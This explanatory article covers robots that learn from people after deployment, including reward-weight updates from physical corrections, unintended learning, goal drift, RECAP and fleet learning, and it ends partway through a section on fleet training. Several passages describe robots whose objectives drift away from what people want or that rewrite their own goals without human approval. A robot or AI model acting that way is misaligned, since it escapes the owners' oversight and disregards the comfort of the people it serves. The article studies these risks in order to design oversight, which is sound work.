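# Robots that learn from working with people: how their goals could change and what oversight that requires

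## What does it mean for a robot to learn from people and to upgrade itself?

A robot that learns from people keeps changing its behaviour after it enters service, because its software draws on what the people around it do. They may push its arm aside, take over by remote control, object aloud or settle into habits. Engineers train most robots' software in simulation or on recorded demonstrations and then freeze it. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of human-shaped robots, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) explain that frozen software becomes a problem over years of use because rooms, tasks and users change, joints wear and sensors drift. Some researchers therefore want a self-upgrading robot, one that starts and makes lasting changes to its own software from its own experience. Recent papers call such robots "self-evolving".

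The subject has no settled name, and "adaptation learning" is a loose label for work that mostly goes by other terms. Co-learning means that a person and a robot adapt to each other and keep the habits that work. Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, is the older study of how a system can learn new tasks without losing the ones it has already mastered. Self-evolving embodied AI is the newest of the established names ("embodied" means that the system acts through a physical body). These terms overlap. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) proposed sorting the mutual kinds partly by duration: co-adaptation over seconds to hours, with habits that may not last; co-learning over hours to weeks, with habits that do; and co-evolution over weeks to years. Usage has not followed this scheme, and *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar,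 Chen and Wang, 2025), a review of this literature, found that "co-adaptation" and "co-learning" are sometimes used interchangeably. About 84 per cent of the papers it classified described adaptation in both directions and about 6 per cent in one direction only, so the prefix "co-" does not always mean that both partners learned.

### A robot arm that carries cups

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm may tilt the mug so far that coffee spills, or it may make no real mistake but hold the mug higher above the table than the person likes. A home version of this arm, which carries cups past the same seated person every day, is a sufficient example for defining the terms.

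The arm's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next movement from what it senses. The rule is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs motor commands. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025), which covers software agents built on large language models, defines a policy as a function that takes an observation and returns a probability distribution over the next action.

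The *objective* is what the arm's learning or planning tries to bring about, and "goal" is the everyday word for it. Here it might be a full cup on the table, delivered promptly and without crowding the person. A *reward function* is an objective in the form of a formula or program that scores outcomes. Losey and colleagues use this one:

```
r = θ · φ − λ‖u_h‖²
```

The symbol φ stands for a list of features of the situation, such as how upright the cup is, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reward weights θ, one number per feature, set how much each feature counts. The last term subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ, for the force u_h that the person applies, so that the arm does not increase its reward by leaving the steering to the person.

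Changing a weight can change the arm's route without any change to its planning software. Suppose only two features matter, distance from the person and speed. A route across the person's lap scores 0.2 for distance and 0.9 for speed, and a route behind the chair scores 0.8 and 0.5. With a weight of 1 on distance and 2 on speed, the lap route totals 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0 and the chair route 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, so the arm crosses the lap. If the weight on distance rises to 2, the totals become 2.2 and 2.6, and the arm goes behind the chair.

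Not every robot contains such a formula. A network trained to copy human demonstrations may have no written reward for carrying cups, in which case an observer can only infer the robot's effective goal from how its arm moves.

An *update* is one lasting change. If the arm raises the weight it gives to distance while carrying a cup, that counts as an update only if the arm stores the new value and uses it tomorrow, rather than dropping it once the cup is on the table.

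### Adapting and self-upgrading

*Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes adaptation, which adjusts behaviour within a given system, from self-evolution, which changes the system that produces the behaviour. Both look like learning from the outside. In the paper's terms, a robot arm that meets heavier mugs and adjusts its network's parameters until its grip is firm has adapted. If the arm reorganises its memory to file spills by person, adds a new module to its network, or makes clearing the empties a task of its own, it has self-evolved, because the system that produces its behaviour is no longer the one its makers installed.

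The distinction is useful, but researchers do not all draw the line in the same place. Feng and colleagues count a change to a network's internal numbers, taken alone, as adaptation. Nguyen and colleagues are willing to count it as self-evolution, provided that it passes three tests, which they take over from Gao and colleagues:

- *Experience.* The change must come from the robot's own record of what happened, from data it generated, or from human feedback, and it must address some specific shortcoming.
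- *Persistence.* The change must last. A passing alteration in behaviour does not count.
- *Autonomy.* The robot must have some mechanism for starting its own exploration, reflection or reconfiguration, even if it also uses data that someone else collected.

Four cases involving the cup-carrying arm show how the tests of experience, persistence and autonomy apply. If a person pushes the arm away and it yields, then swings back to its old path, no change persists. If the manufacturer sends every household the same new version of the software, the change persists but doesn't come from this arm's experience. If a technician collects a month of logged pushes and retrains the policy on them, the change comes from experience and persists, but it isn't autonomous because the arm did not start it. The change passes all three tests only if the arm itself detects that people keep pushing it at the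 same spot and starts the retraining.

In practice, the autonomy test is loose. Nguyen and colleagues also divide self-evolution into active, which the robot initiates, and passive, which only outside data and control set off. Strictly passive change is hard to reconcile with a requirement that the robot start things itself, yet 18 of the 32 entries in their table of representative methods are labeled passive. One of these is HIL-SERL, a training method for robot arms in which a human operator steps in to correct the robot. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in software. They set no rigid threshold for inclusion and call full self-evolution without human intervention an aspiration rather than the current norm.

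Learning from people and self-upgrading overlap, but they are not the same. A robot can learn a great deal from people's corrections without initiating any of that learning, and it could in principle rewrite much of itself without consulting anyone.

No system has yet realised the full loop, in which memory, tasks, predictions, model and body all change together, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. They describe their framework as a vision, with existing studies as partial building blocks. Their closest counterpart to the cup-carrying arm is a worked illustration, not an experiment, in which a user asks a home robot for tea. The robot recalls the user's preferences, breaks the job into steps, predicts whether a path will be blocked and, if necessary, has its gripper replaced. Claims about self-upgrading robots therefore rest on experiments with separate parts of the loop, on software agents,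 or on argument.

### What can change, and when

Nguyen and colleagues describe a deployed robot in terms of five parts, and an update may change any of them. They write about humanoids, but the list applies equally well to a single robot arm.

| Part | What it holds | A possible update in the cup-carrying arm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule for choosing the next movement | A retrained network takes a wider curve round the chair |
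| Perception | The software that turns sensor data into an estimate of the scene | The arm gets better at spotting a clear glass against a window |
| Memory | Stored experience, learned skills, and a learned model that predicts what an action will lead to | The arm adds a skill for cups on saucers |
| Planning workflow | The way the robot breaks a task into steps | The arm checks for free space on the table before it lifts the cup |
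| Body model | What the software assumes about the robot's own shape, calibration, sensors and motors | The arm corrects for a worn elbow joint |

These parts depend on one another. A new gripper makes the body model wrong, which may make the policy squeeze too hard. A software agent has no counterpart to the body model, since code does not wear out with use. The body model matters for safety because a simulation that tests a proposed change can be no more accurate than the body model it uses.

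The five listed parts do not include the objective. When Nguyen and colleagues classify a method that learns a person's preferences, they put the objective among the settings of the update mechanism, which changes the other parts. They treat a robot writing its own rewards mainly as a change to the planning workflow. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, count the task as one of the components that evolve. The disagreement is partly about classification, but it matters in practice because someone who inspects only the five listed parts could miss a change in the arm's objective.

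Updates also run on a different clock from movement. In the fast loop, which lasts milliseconds to seconds, the five parts stay fixed and the arm simply acts: it senses, consults its policy and moves. In the slow loop, over hours to months, the robot turns accumulated experience into a proposed new version of itself, which should pass an acceptance check before it replaces the old one. Nguyen and colleagues give the slow loop an objective of its own. In simplified notation:

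```
V = expected value of Σ γ^τ · (U − a·D − b·R)
```

The sum runs over successive updates, numbered τ, and γ makes later ones count for less. U is the usefulness of the robot's work between one update and the next. D is a penalty for changing faster than anyone can verify the changes, R is a penalty for losing skills the robot already had, and a and b are the weights of the two penalties. Every version must also stay within a set of safe states. If b is large, the arm keeps using its old routes after the furniture has moved. If a and b are both small, it may learn the new room quickly but forget how to carry a full cup. The formula takes U as given, so if U counts fast deliveries but leaves out the person's comfort, V can rise while the arm gets worse.

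Learning from pushes does not fit neatly into this two-speed picture. Losey and colleagues' method revises the reward weights while the arm is carrying an object, so that it finishes the same task differently. In Nguyen and colleagues' terms, this is an upgrade only if the robot keeps the revised weights after the task ends.

### Three meanings of "changing its goal"

People who say a robot's goal has changed may mean any of three events, and no single safeguard will work for all of them.

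A robot's goals can change in the sense that it revises its estimate of what a person wants. In Losey and colleagues' set-up, only the person knows the true weights, and the robot arm has to guess them. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a robot that starts from weights θ⁰, which do not match the person's true weights θ\*, and tries to learn θ\* from a series of corrections. The robot's working objective changes, but the true weights it is trying to match stay fixed. Oversight here means letting the person see and correct what the robot has inferred. That is easier when designers keep preferences outside the network, as explicit settings or force limits, because people can then inspect and reverse them without retraining, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. They also note that a robot gets no clear signal when the person it serves has changed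 their mind.

Goal drift differs in that nobody decides on it and the reward function need not change. Suppose the seated person leans back a little whenever the arm comes near. The arm's records show quick deliveries and no contact. It retrains on those records, passes slightly closer, and the person leans back further. After some months, the arm in effect pursues speed at the expense of the person's space, though its reward function is the same as when it arrived. The owner had no single moment at which to refuse permission. Measurement over time could catch the drift, for example by running this month's version and last year's on the same test carries and comparing how close they come to the person. Nguyen and colleagues argue more generally that evaluators should follow the whole course of a robot's changes instead of testing one version.

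A robot may also rewrite the objective itself. Feng and colleagues include this in their framework as "task self-switching", in which an agent adjusts its goal without a person specifying it again. They regard it as harder to engineer than memory updating, and list goal drift and unsafe task generation among the obstacles. Nguyen and colleagues describe a partial version called Eureka, in which a language model writes candidate reward functions as code, trains a robot on each and revises the code according to the results. Across 29 environments, its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of tasks. A person can read the code and compare versions line by line, but a reward that yields high performance may still miss what people intended. Since a rewrite is a distinct event, a person can approve or refuse it beforehand, and Feng and colleagues call for human authorisation of changes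 to task objectives in safety-critical uses.

A revised estimate of what a person wants and a rewritten objective can look the same inside a robot arm. In both cases, the weight on distance might change from 1 to 2. The difference is whether that weight is supposed to match what the person wants. If the person objects that the old route was fine and the weight moves back, the arm was estimating. If the objection has no effect on the weight, the arm has acquired its own objective, whatever its designers call the procedure.

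The robot's estimate of what a person wants can also drift. Losey and colleagues stress that people's pushes are noisy, and that someone who means to lower the cup may tilt it as well. An arm that treats every part of the push as intentional will learn something the person didn't mean to teach it. If it stores that error each evening, it starts the next day with a worse estimate, and after enough evenings its working objective may be far from anything the person wanted.

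## How does a robot turn a person's correction into a goal?

When a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push shows that the arm's path was wrong at that point, but not why. The arm may have been too close to the laptop, too high, too fast or heading for the wrong end of the table, and each explanation implies a different path for the rest of the task.

Most robots don't turn a person's correction into a goal. Under impedance control, the most common method of handling contact with people, an arm behaves as if springs tied it to its planned path, so it yields to a push and swings back when the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead treated the push as evidence about the reward function. The arm had planned the best path it could find under its current reward weights, so if someone felt the need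 to interrupt it, the weights were probably wrong. Their method, which Losey and colleagues later extended, revises the weights while the arm is still doing the task.

### From a push to new weights

The method applies the weighted sum of features to a whole path: Φ lists each feature's total along the path, and the path's reward is θ · Φ. The arm then repeats this cycle:

1. *Plan.* The arm searches for the path with the highest reward under its current weights and follows it with impedance control, so that people can move it safely.
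2. *Bend the path.* When someone pushes, the arm estimates the path that the person would have preferred by bending its own path in the direction of the push.
3. *Compare.* The arm totals the features along the bent path and along the planned path, and takes the difference.
4. *Update the weights.* Each weight moves by a step size, α, times the difference in its feature.
5. *Replan.* The arm searches again under the new weights.

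In symbols, steps 2 and 4 are:

```
corrected path = planned path + μ A⁻¹ U
θ_new = θ_old + α · (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)
```

U is the force of the push at the moment it occurred and zero at every other moment, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A links each point of the path to its neighbours, so a push at one point smoothly bends a stretch of the path and leaves the two ends where they were. In step 5 the arm replans from the original start, not from wherever the push has left it. Otherwise the arm would never resist the person's hand, and the person could not tell where it was heading.

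The arm could keep the bent path without updating its weights. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation in which a robot carries coffee past a laptop. Bending the path alone produced local changes that accumulated with each push. With the weight update, the robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. An updated weight also applies elsewhere in the same task, so if someone pushes the arm closer to one table, it will pass closer to the next one too.

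Bajcsy and colleagues derive the update rule from a model of the person. The model treats people as "noisily rational", meaning that they are more likely to give a push the higher the reward of the path it implies, minus a penalty for effort. This is an approximation, and Kwon, Biyik and colleagues found in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) that people facing risk depart from it. An exact solution would assign a probability to every possible set of weights and plan with all of them in mind, and such uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to defer to people. But the calculation is far too slow for an arm that must respond within a second or so. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore have the robot keep only its best guess and plan as if it will learn the true weights at the next step. As a result, the arm never moves in order to find out what the person wants, and learns only when somebody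 pushes it.

After these shortcuts, the best guess is the θ that maximises:

```
Σ θ · (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α
```

The sum covers all the pushes so far and favours weights under which the corrected paths score much higher than the planned ones. The last term penalises weights far from the starting guess, θ₀. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ₀ plus α times the sum of all the feature differences, which is the same result as applying the update rule after each push. The step size α therefore determines how readily the weights move away from the starting guess. The effect of a push never fades with time, so a mistaken push in the first second counts as much as the latest correction until someone pushes the other way.

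In a simulation simple enough to keep the full range of probabilities, the shortcuts made the robot perform only slightly worse. Losey and colleagues measured regret, the reward a robot loses compared with the ideal path, on a normalised scale. Regret was 0.62 for the fast method, which used the shortcuts, and 0.55 for the method that kept the full range.

The plus sign in the rule is correct when θ · Φ is a reward, which the arm maximises. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats θ · Φ as a cost, which the arm minimises, so it uses a minus sign in the same rule. Feature names can also be misleading. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a push that brings the coffee closer to the table raises the weight on "distance-to-table". With a plus sign, that is right only if the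 feature measures closeness, because the weight would fall if it measured distance.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-joint arm. The arm carried a cup in three tasks. It was set up to tilt the cup in one, carry it too high in another and pass it over a laptop in the third. Each participant tried every task twice with the learning arm and twice with plain impedance control. The experimenters could not observe participants' own preferences, so they chose the objective themselves and showed participants the path the arm should take. Participants used significantly less force and time to correct the learning arm, and its paths were significantly closer to the intended ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for impedance control.

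Participants did not find the arm more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it would "seem to fall into another mode". This matters for oversight because a person who cannot tell what the arm learned from a push cannot tell whether it learned the wrong thing. The study was also an easy test of the learning itself, because the arm had only one weight to learn in each task, so a push could not teach it something about the wrong feature.

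### How three pushes can teach the wrong lesson

A made-up example with two features shows what can go wrong. Suppose the arm scores paths by closeness to the table and distance from the seated person. Its weights start at (0, 0.5), so it ignores height and keeps away from the person. The person wants the cup lower and pulls the arm down. Because the person sits on one side of the table, the pull also brings the arm closer to them. Each pull changes the features by (+0.5, −0.2), and the step size is 1.

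| Pushes so far | Weight on closeness to the table | Weight on distance from the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.1 |

After one push, the arm has learned what the person intended, plus a little that was unintentional. After three pushes, the weight on distance from the person is negative, so the arm is rewarded for passing closer to them, though nobody asked for that.

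Suppose two routes each score 0.8 for closeness to the table, but one passes near the person and scores 0.3 for distance, while the other keeps clear and scores 0.7. Under the weights (1.5, −0.1), the near route totals 1.17 and the clear route 1.13, so the arm takes the near one. If the weight on distance had stayed at 0.5, the totals would have been 1.35 and 1.55, and the arm would have kept clear.

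Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*. The example exaggerates the effect by making all three pushes identical. In practice, the arm replans after each push, so its path moves closer to the one the person wants and later pushes should be smaller. The person may also notice the arm closing in and push it back. Accidental errors in random directions would partly cancel out. The damage comes from errors that go in the same direction each time, because the update rule can't distinguish them from what the person wants.

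### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is about only one feature. If a person meant to change just one weight, the push should change the features in the same way that changing this weight would change them on the arm's best path. The arm could compare the push with the expected effect of each weight and pick the best match. Computing those effects takes too long during a task, so they also assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The arm then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. They normalise the features first because the comparison is fair only if all the features are on a common scale.

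In the made-up example, closeness to the table changes by 0.5 and distance from the person by only 0.2. The arm therefore updates the weight on closeness, and after three pushes the weights are (1.5, 0.5). The arm has learned to carry the cup low and still keeps its distance from the person.

The remedy has two drawbacks. Someone who wants to fix two faults with one push will fix only one and must push again for the other. The rule also fails whenever the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If a push lowers the cup by 0.2 on the common scale and accidentally tilts it by 0.3, the arm learns about tilt and discards the change in height that the person intended. Updating all the weights would at least have taught it something about height.

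In simulations, the two update rules performed identically when the person corrected the robot perfectly, but updating one weight at a time appeared clearly better when the corrections were imperfect. Losey and colleagues made them imperfect by adding random noise and a tendency to pull the robot towards the person's own body. The person then had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps on average when the robot updated all the weights, and during 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The robot that updated all the weights needed more correction because it learned a false preference early on, which the person then had to undo.

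Results with real people were more mixed. Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, taught a seven-joint arm to carry a cup to a table. In one task, the arm started with one wrong weight, so it carried the cup too high. In the other, it started with two wrong weights, so it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Everyone used both update rules on both tasks and knew which rule the arm was using.

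| What Losey and colleagues measured | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One at a time was better |
| Error in cup angle on the learned path | One at a time was better | One at a time was better |
| Error in height on the learned path | All at once was better | One at a time was better |
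| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |
| Force and time spent on correcting | No significant difference | No significant difference |

One-at-a-time updating protected the weight that was already right, but it corrected the height less well when only the height was wrong. A plausible reason, which the study did not test, is that some pushes changed the angle more than the height, so the rule updated the wrong feature. Losey and colleagues conclude that one-at-a-time updating helps when a robot has several things to learn, but that its value for simple tasks is still unclear.

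The paths the arm followed during the study did not differ significantly in overall quality between the two rules. The advantage of one-at-a-time updating was mostly in the weights the arm held at the end. That gain is modest if the robot discards its weights once the cup is on the table, but it matters more if the robot stores them and starts from them the next day. Neither study tested a robot that reuses its weights this way, and Bajcsy and colleagues leave open how and when a robot should carry a learned objective over to a new task.

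### When the person cares about something the robot cannot represent

Both update rules assume that the list of features contains whatever the person cares about. Suppose the arm's list contains only height above the table, and the person twists the arm's wrist to stop a mug from tipping. The twist also happens to raise or lower the arm a little. The arm can interpret any push only as a correction to its height, so it changes the weight on height.

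Keeping track of uncertainty does not solve the problem, because a robot can assign a probability to every set of weights and still assume that one of them must be right. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) notes that such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. In a later, fuller version of this work by Bobu and colleagues, the robot estimates how well its known features can explain a push, and learns less from the push when they explain it badly.

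The estimate depends on effort. People generally don't push harder than they need to. If someone wants the cup lower, the efficient push is straight down. If the person instead pushes mostly sideways and the cup sinks slightly, then a much smaller push would have achieved the same change in height, and height was probably not the point. Bobu and colleagues turn this idea into a confidence score, β:

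```
β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))
```

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push (seven for an arm with seven joints), and λ is the penalty on effort. In a made-up example, k is 7, λ is 1 and the squared size of the push is 1.2. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 1.0, β is 17.5. If it has a squared size of 0.1, β falls to about 3.2, because most of the effort in the second case went into something that the arm's features do not measure.

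The arm still needs to know which values of β count as low. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew in each case whether the arm's features covered it. From these samples they worked out how likely each value of β is for a push that the features explain and for one that they do not. In the reward notation used above, the update becomes:

```
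θ_new = θ_old + α · w · (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)
```

The factor w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the probability that the known features explain the push. At w = 1 the update matches the original rule, and at w = 0 the arm learns nothing. In the made-up example with the table and the seated person, a push with w = 0.1 would move the weights from (0, 0.5) to (0.05, 0.48), instead of to (0.5, 0.3) under the original rule. People often change several features by accident, so Bobu and colleagues calculate β separately for each feature. This also gives the method some protection against unintended learning among known features.

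In one example, a robot arm had a weight for its distance from the table but none for cup angle. When a person kept correcting the angle, the original rule wrongly changed the distance weight, and the arm's path became jerky and oscillated. With the confidence estimate, the arm computed a low β, changed the weight very little and moved smoothly. When the person corrected the distance from the table instead, both versions learned the right weight. The 2018 paper also reports that the confidence estimate reduced unintended learning in an in-person study with a robot arm.

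The same test works when people demonstrate a whole task by guiding the arm through it. In one illustration, the arm's list of features contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The arm inferred the right weights with fairly high confidence from a real person's imperfect demonstration of staying near the table. A perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which wasn't on the list, left the probabilities spread over all the possible weights at the lowest levels of confidence. The method could therefore distinguish an imperfect demonstration of a listed feature from a demonstration that depended on a missing one.

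The confidence estimate keeps the arm from learning the wrong lesson, but it doesn't teach the arm to hold the mug upright, so the designer still has to decide what the arm should do next. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification, while a robot assisting at close quarters may be right to dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing the correction keeps it from distorting the weights, but the person then has to hold the arm back by hand, as under impedance control. It is also a risky default, because the person may have an important reason that the designers failed to anticipate. Asking takes longer but seems safer wherever the task allows the arm to pause.

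The method can fail when a person wants something that the robot's features don't capture but pushes in a way that those features explain fairly well. The robot then mistakes the gap in its knowledge for ordinary noise. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as robots become able to represent a wider range of objectives, because a richer set of explanations can fit almost any single push. Only a large number of varied corrections would expose the problem. The researchers' experiments used short lists of features and simple carrying tasks. Large models trained on takeovers have no such list to test a push against.

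### Corrections that make sense only together

The update rule adds up pushes as if each were independent of the others. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* shows how this can go wrong when a single push cannot fix everything. Two robot arms carry a bag of groceries between them, and one is heading for an obstacle. The person can attend to only one arm at a time. Pushing that arm clear of the obstacle also moves it closer to the other and squeezes the bag, so the person then adjusts the other arm. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation concludes that the person wants the bag squeezed.

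A robot that learns only from the finished path avoids that mistake, but it learns nothing during the task. The finished path can also mislead it, because the robot may have kept the right distance from the obstacle in some parts and held the bag correctly in others, without ever doing both at once.

The sequence method scores each candidate set of weights against all the pushes so far. In simplified notation, with K pushes:

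```
D(θ) = Σ d^(K−i) · R(path after push i; θ) − g · Σ (effort of push i)²
```

R is the reward of the path under the candidate weights, d makes earlier pushes count for less, and g sets how much effort matters. Intermediate paths count because people avoid corrections that cause a disaster along the way, such as crushing the groceries, even if those corrections would reach a good result with fewer pushes. The robot then compares D(θ) with the best score that any sequence of K pushes could have achieved under the same weights. If the person's pushes look wasteful or pointless under some set of weights, the person probably has different weights in mind.

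Finding the best sequence is slow because the robot must search over the timing and force of every push. It therefore computes the best sequences beforehand for a sample of candidate weights and looks them up during the task. In an online navigation game and an in-person task with a robot, the method outperformed learning from separate pushes and learning from the final path. The method relaxes the assumption that pushes are unrelated, but it still relies on a fixed list of features, and the robot could mistake a slip for a deliberate correction if it recurs in the same direction with every push.

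### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

All of these methods learn from movements of the robot, and some preferences are hard to express that way. When a person drags an arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table and from any cup beside the laptop, its path gets longer, and its posture changes. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the person change the scene instead of the robot's movement. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Speed, posture and path length stay the same, so only the object that moved can explain the edit.

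The FERRET system extends an earlier method in which people teach a robot a feature missing from its list. To teach "avoid the laptop", a person guides the arm from a position above the laptop to one well away from it. A neural network learns from a few such traces to output a number that decreases along each one. FERRET also accepts traces in which the object moves. People can record both kinds in extended reality, where a virtual arm can hover over a virtual laptop without endangering a real one. They can also swap a full virtual cup for an empty one to show that the contents matter.

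The clearest result comes from the scene with a cup beside the laptop, where the robot needs to avoid only the laptop. When the traces moved the robot, all of the networks failed to distinguish the laptop from the cup and marked the area around both as one to avoid. When the traces moved the laptop, one version of FERRET, which receives hand-designed measurements of the gripper's position relative to each object, learned something close to the correct feature. Two other versions, which infer the relations between objects, marked too wide an area. The earlier method could not connect the feature with the laptop, because its inputs contain too little information about the scene.

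Another test used a conditional preference, which was to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The two versions that work out relations for themselves did best on the closed cup, with almost no error. The evidence in this test came from the robot's movements and from traces marked "no preference" for the closed cup, so the result supports giving the network information about objects more than it supports editing the scene.

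Combining different kinds of feedback is an older idea with its own difficulties. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that earlier methods needed either advance knowledge of the tasks a person might have in mind or a long process of trial and error to find the best path. Scene edits give the robot evidence that pushes cannot, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary people would use them well. Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves, and a study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene is still to come. FERRET also learns only the feature, meaning which places count as too close to the laptop and for which cups. It does not learn how much that feature should count against a quick delivery. Ngui and colleagues hope to infer this weight from edits that make a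 motion only just acceptable, but they have not yet tried it.

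## What do today's robots learn from people after deployment?

The arm in Losey and colleagues' experiments learned by changing a few reward weights, which an engineer could read. Many newer robots run instead on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements and has no such weights. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls these models the dominant framework for robots that learn to handle objects. Correcting such a robot changes some of the network's billions of internal numbers, and no single number represents what the person wanted.

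Engineers first train these models to copy demonstrations, which people record by steering a robot by remote control. A robot trained this way can at best match the people it copies, and small errors lead it into situations that nobody demonstrated. Sa and colleagues identify reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and learns from a score, as the emerging way to overcome these limits. People still contribute to this practice by taking over when the robot errs and judging whether it succeeded.

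### How RECAP learns from takeovers and practice

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6, a model trained with a method called RECAP. RECAP starts from a general model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which engineers then tune on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π\*0.6*, 2025).

The robot then works at that task. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and during some attempts an expert operator watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. A takeover may prevent a serious failure or show the robot how to recover.

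A second, smaller network, called the value network, learns from all these attempts to estimate how well each moment is going. It measures progress in time. The reward function subtracts 1 for every step the robot takes, adds nothing when the task ends in success and subtracts a large constant when it ends in failure. The value of a moment is therefore minus the number of steps still needed, or a large negative number if the attempt is likely to fail. Comparing two moments shows whether the movements between them helped:

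```
advantage = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + (value after them) − (value now)
```

The robot takes 50 steps a second, so the advantage calculation looks one second ahead. In a made-up example, the network estimates that 400 steps remain as the robot reaches for a cup, which gives a value of −400. If it estimates a second later that 330 remain, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the estimate fell by 70 steps while the robot took only 50. If the robot fumbles and the new estimate is 380 steps, the advantage is −30.

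RECAP next labels each action positive or negative. The cut-off is a percentile, so "positive" does not always mean better than expected. Engineers generally set it so that about 40 per cent of the actions in the robot's own attempts count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did successfully but slowly, they lowered the share to about 10 per cent.

Finally, the model trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra piece of text in its input. It learns which actions are typical of moments marked positive and which are typical of the rest. When the robot goes back to work, it always receives the positive label. In simplified notation:

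```
π_new(a | o) ∝ π_old(a | o) · [π_old(a | I, o) / π_old(a | o)]^β
```

Here, a is an action, o is what the robot senses and I is the positive label. π_old is the mixture of human and robot behaviour in the data. When β is 1, the right-hand side reduces to π_old(a | I, o), which is the model with the positive label switched on. A larger β exaggerates the difference between good actions and ordinary ones. Amin and colleagues found that high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

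Engineers can repeat the whole cycle. Each round, they start again from the original general model and train it on all the data collected so far, instead of continuing from the latest version, because starting over helped avoid drift over several rounds.

Takeovers have a limited role in this method. They interrupt the work, their quality varies even among experts, and they do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. The company used none in the T-shirt task, because a robot that folds almost as fast as the expert is hard to correct.

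| Task | Time limit | Attempts used for learning | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 unaided in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50 per cent; success above 90 per cent |
| Folding varied laundry, scored on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 unaided, 287 with takeovers | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 unaided, 429 with takeovers | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
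| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | 600 unaided, 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds | Throughput fell after the first round and doubled after the second |

Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, and the baseline is the same model tuned only on demonstrations. The final success rate was about 90 per cent or higher on every task except varied laundry. The company also had a robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. A factory used the boxes its robots assembled for real packaging.

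All these results come from the model's developer, Physical Intelligence, which also collected the data and ran the trials, and the success rates depend on human raters' judgements. It is also unclear how much people's corrections contributed to one result, in which a robot folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up 97 per cent of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts. The main text presents this as learning without any takeovers, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same test.

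The reward function contains only success and time. If a robot trained this way carried cups past a seated person, a detour behind the chair would lower its reward by adding steps, and nothing in the formula would offset that. The person's comfort could affect training only if raters failed the attempts that came too close, or if an operator took over and steered the longer way round. Even then, the model would learn movements for that situation, and nobody could look up how much weight it gave to the person's space.

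### Ninety-six robots with one shared policy

A takeover needs a skilled operator at the controls, which becomes expensive as the number of robots grows. In October 2026, Yu, Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI reported in *Learning from Fleet Experience* that they had used demonstrations and takeovers only to get their robots started. After that, operators reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and all the movements the robots learned to copy came from their own attempts.

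The second stage, called FERT, uses failures to decide which successes to study:

1. The system takes about three seconds of a failed attempt, ending a third of a second before it stopped.
2. It searches the fleet's pool of successful attempts for stretches in which the camera views and joint positions look most similar, and keeps the ten best matches with a second added at each end.
3. Training draws on these stretches more often. The robots never copy the failed movements themselves.

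A simple rule sets how often training draws on each short sequence of successful movements:

```
new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the sequence inside a matched stretch
```

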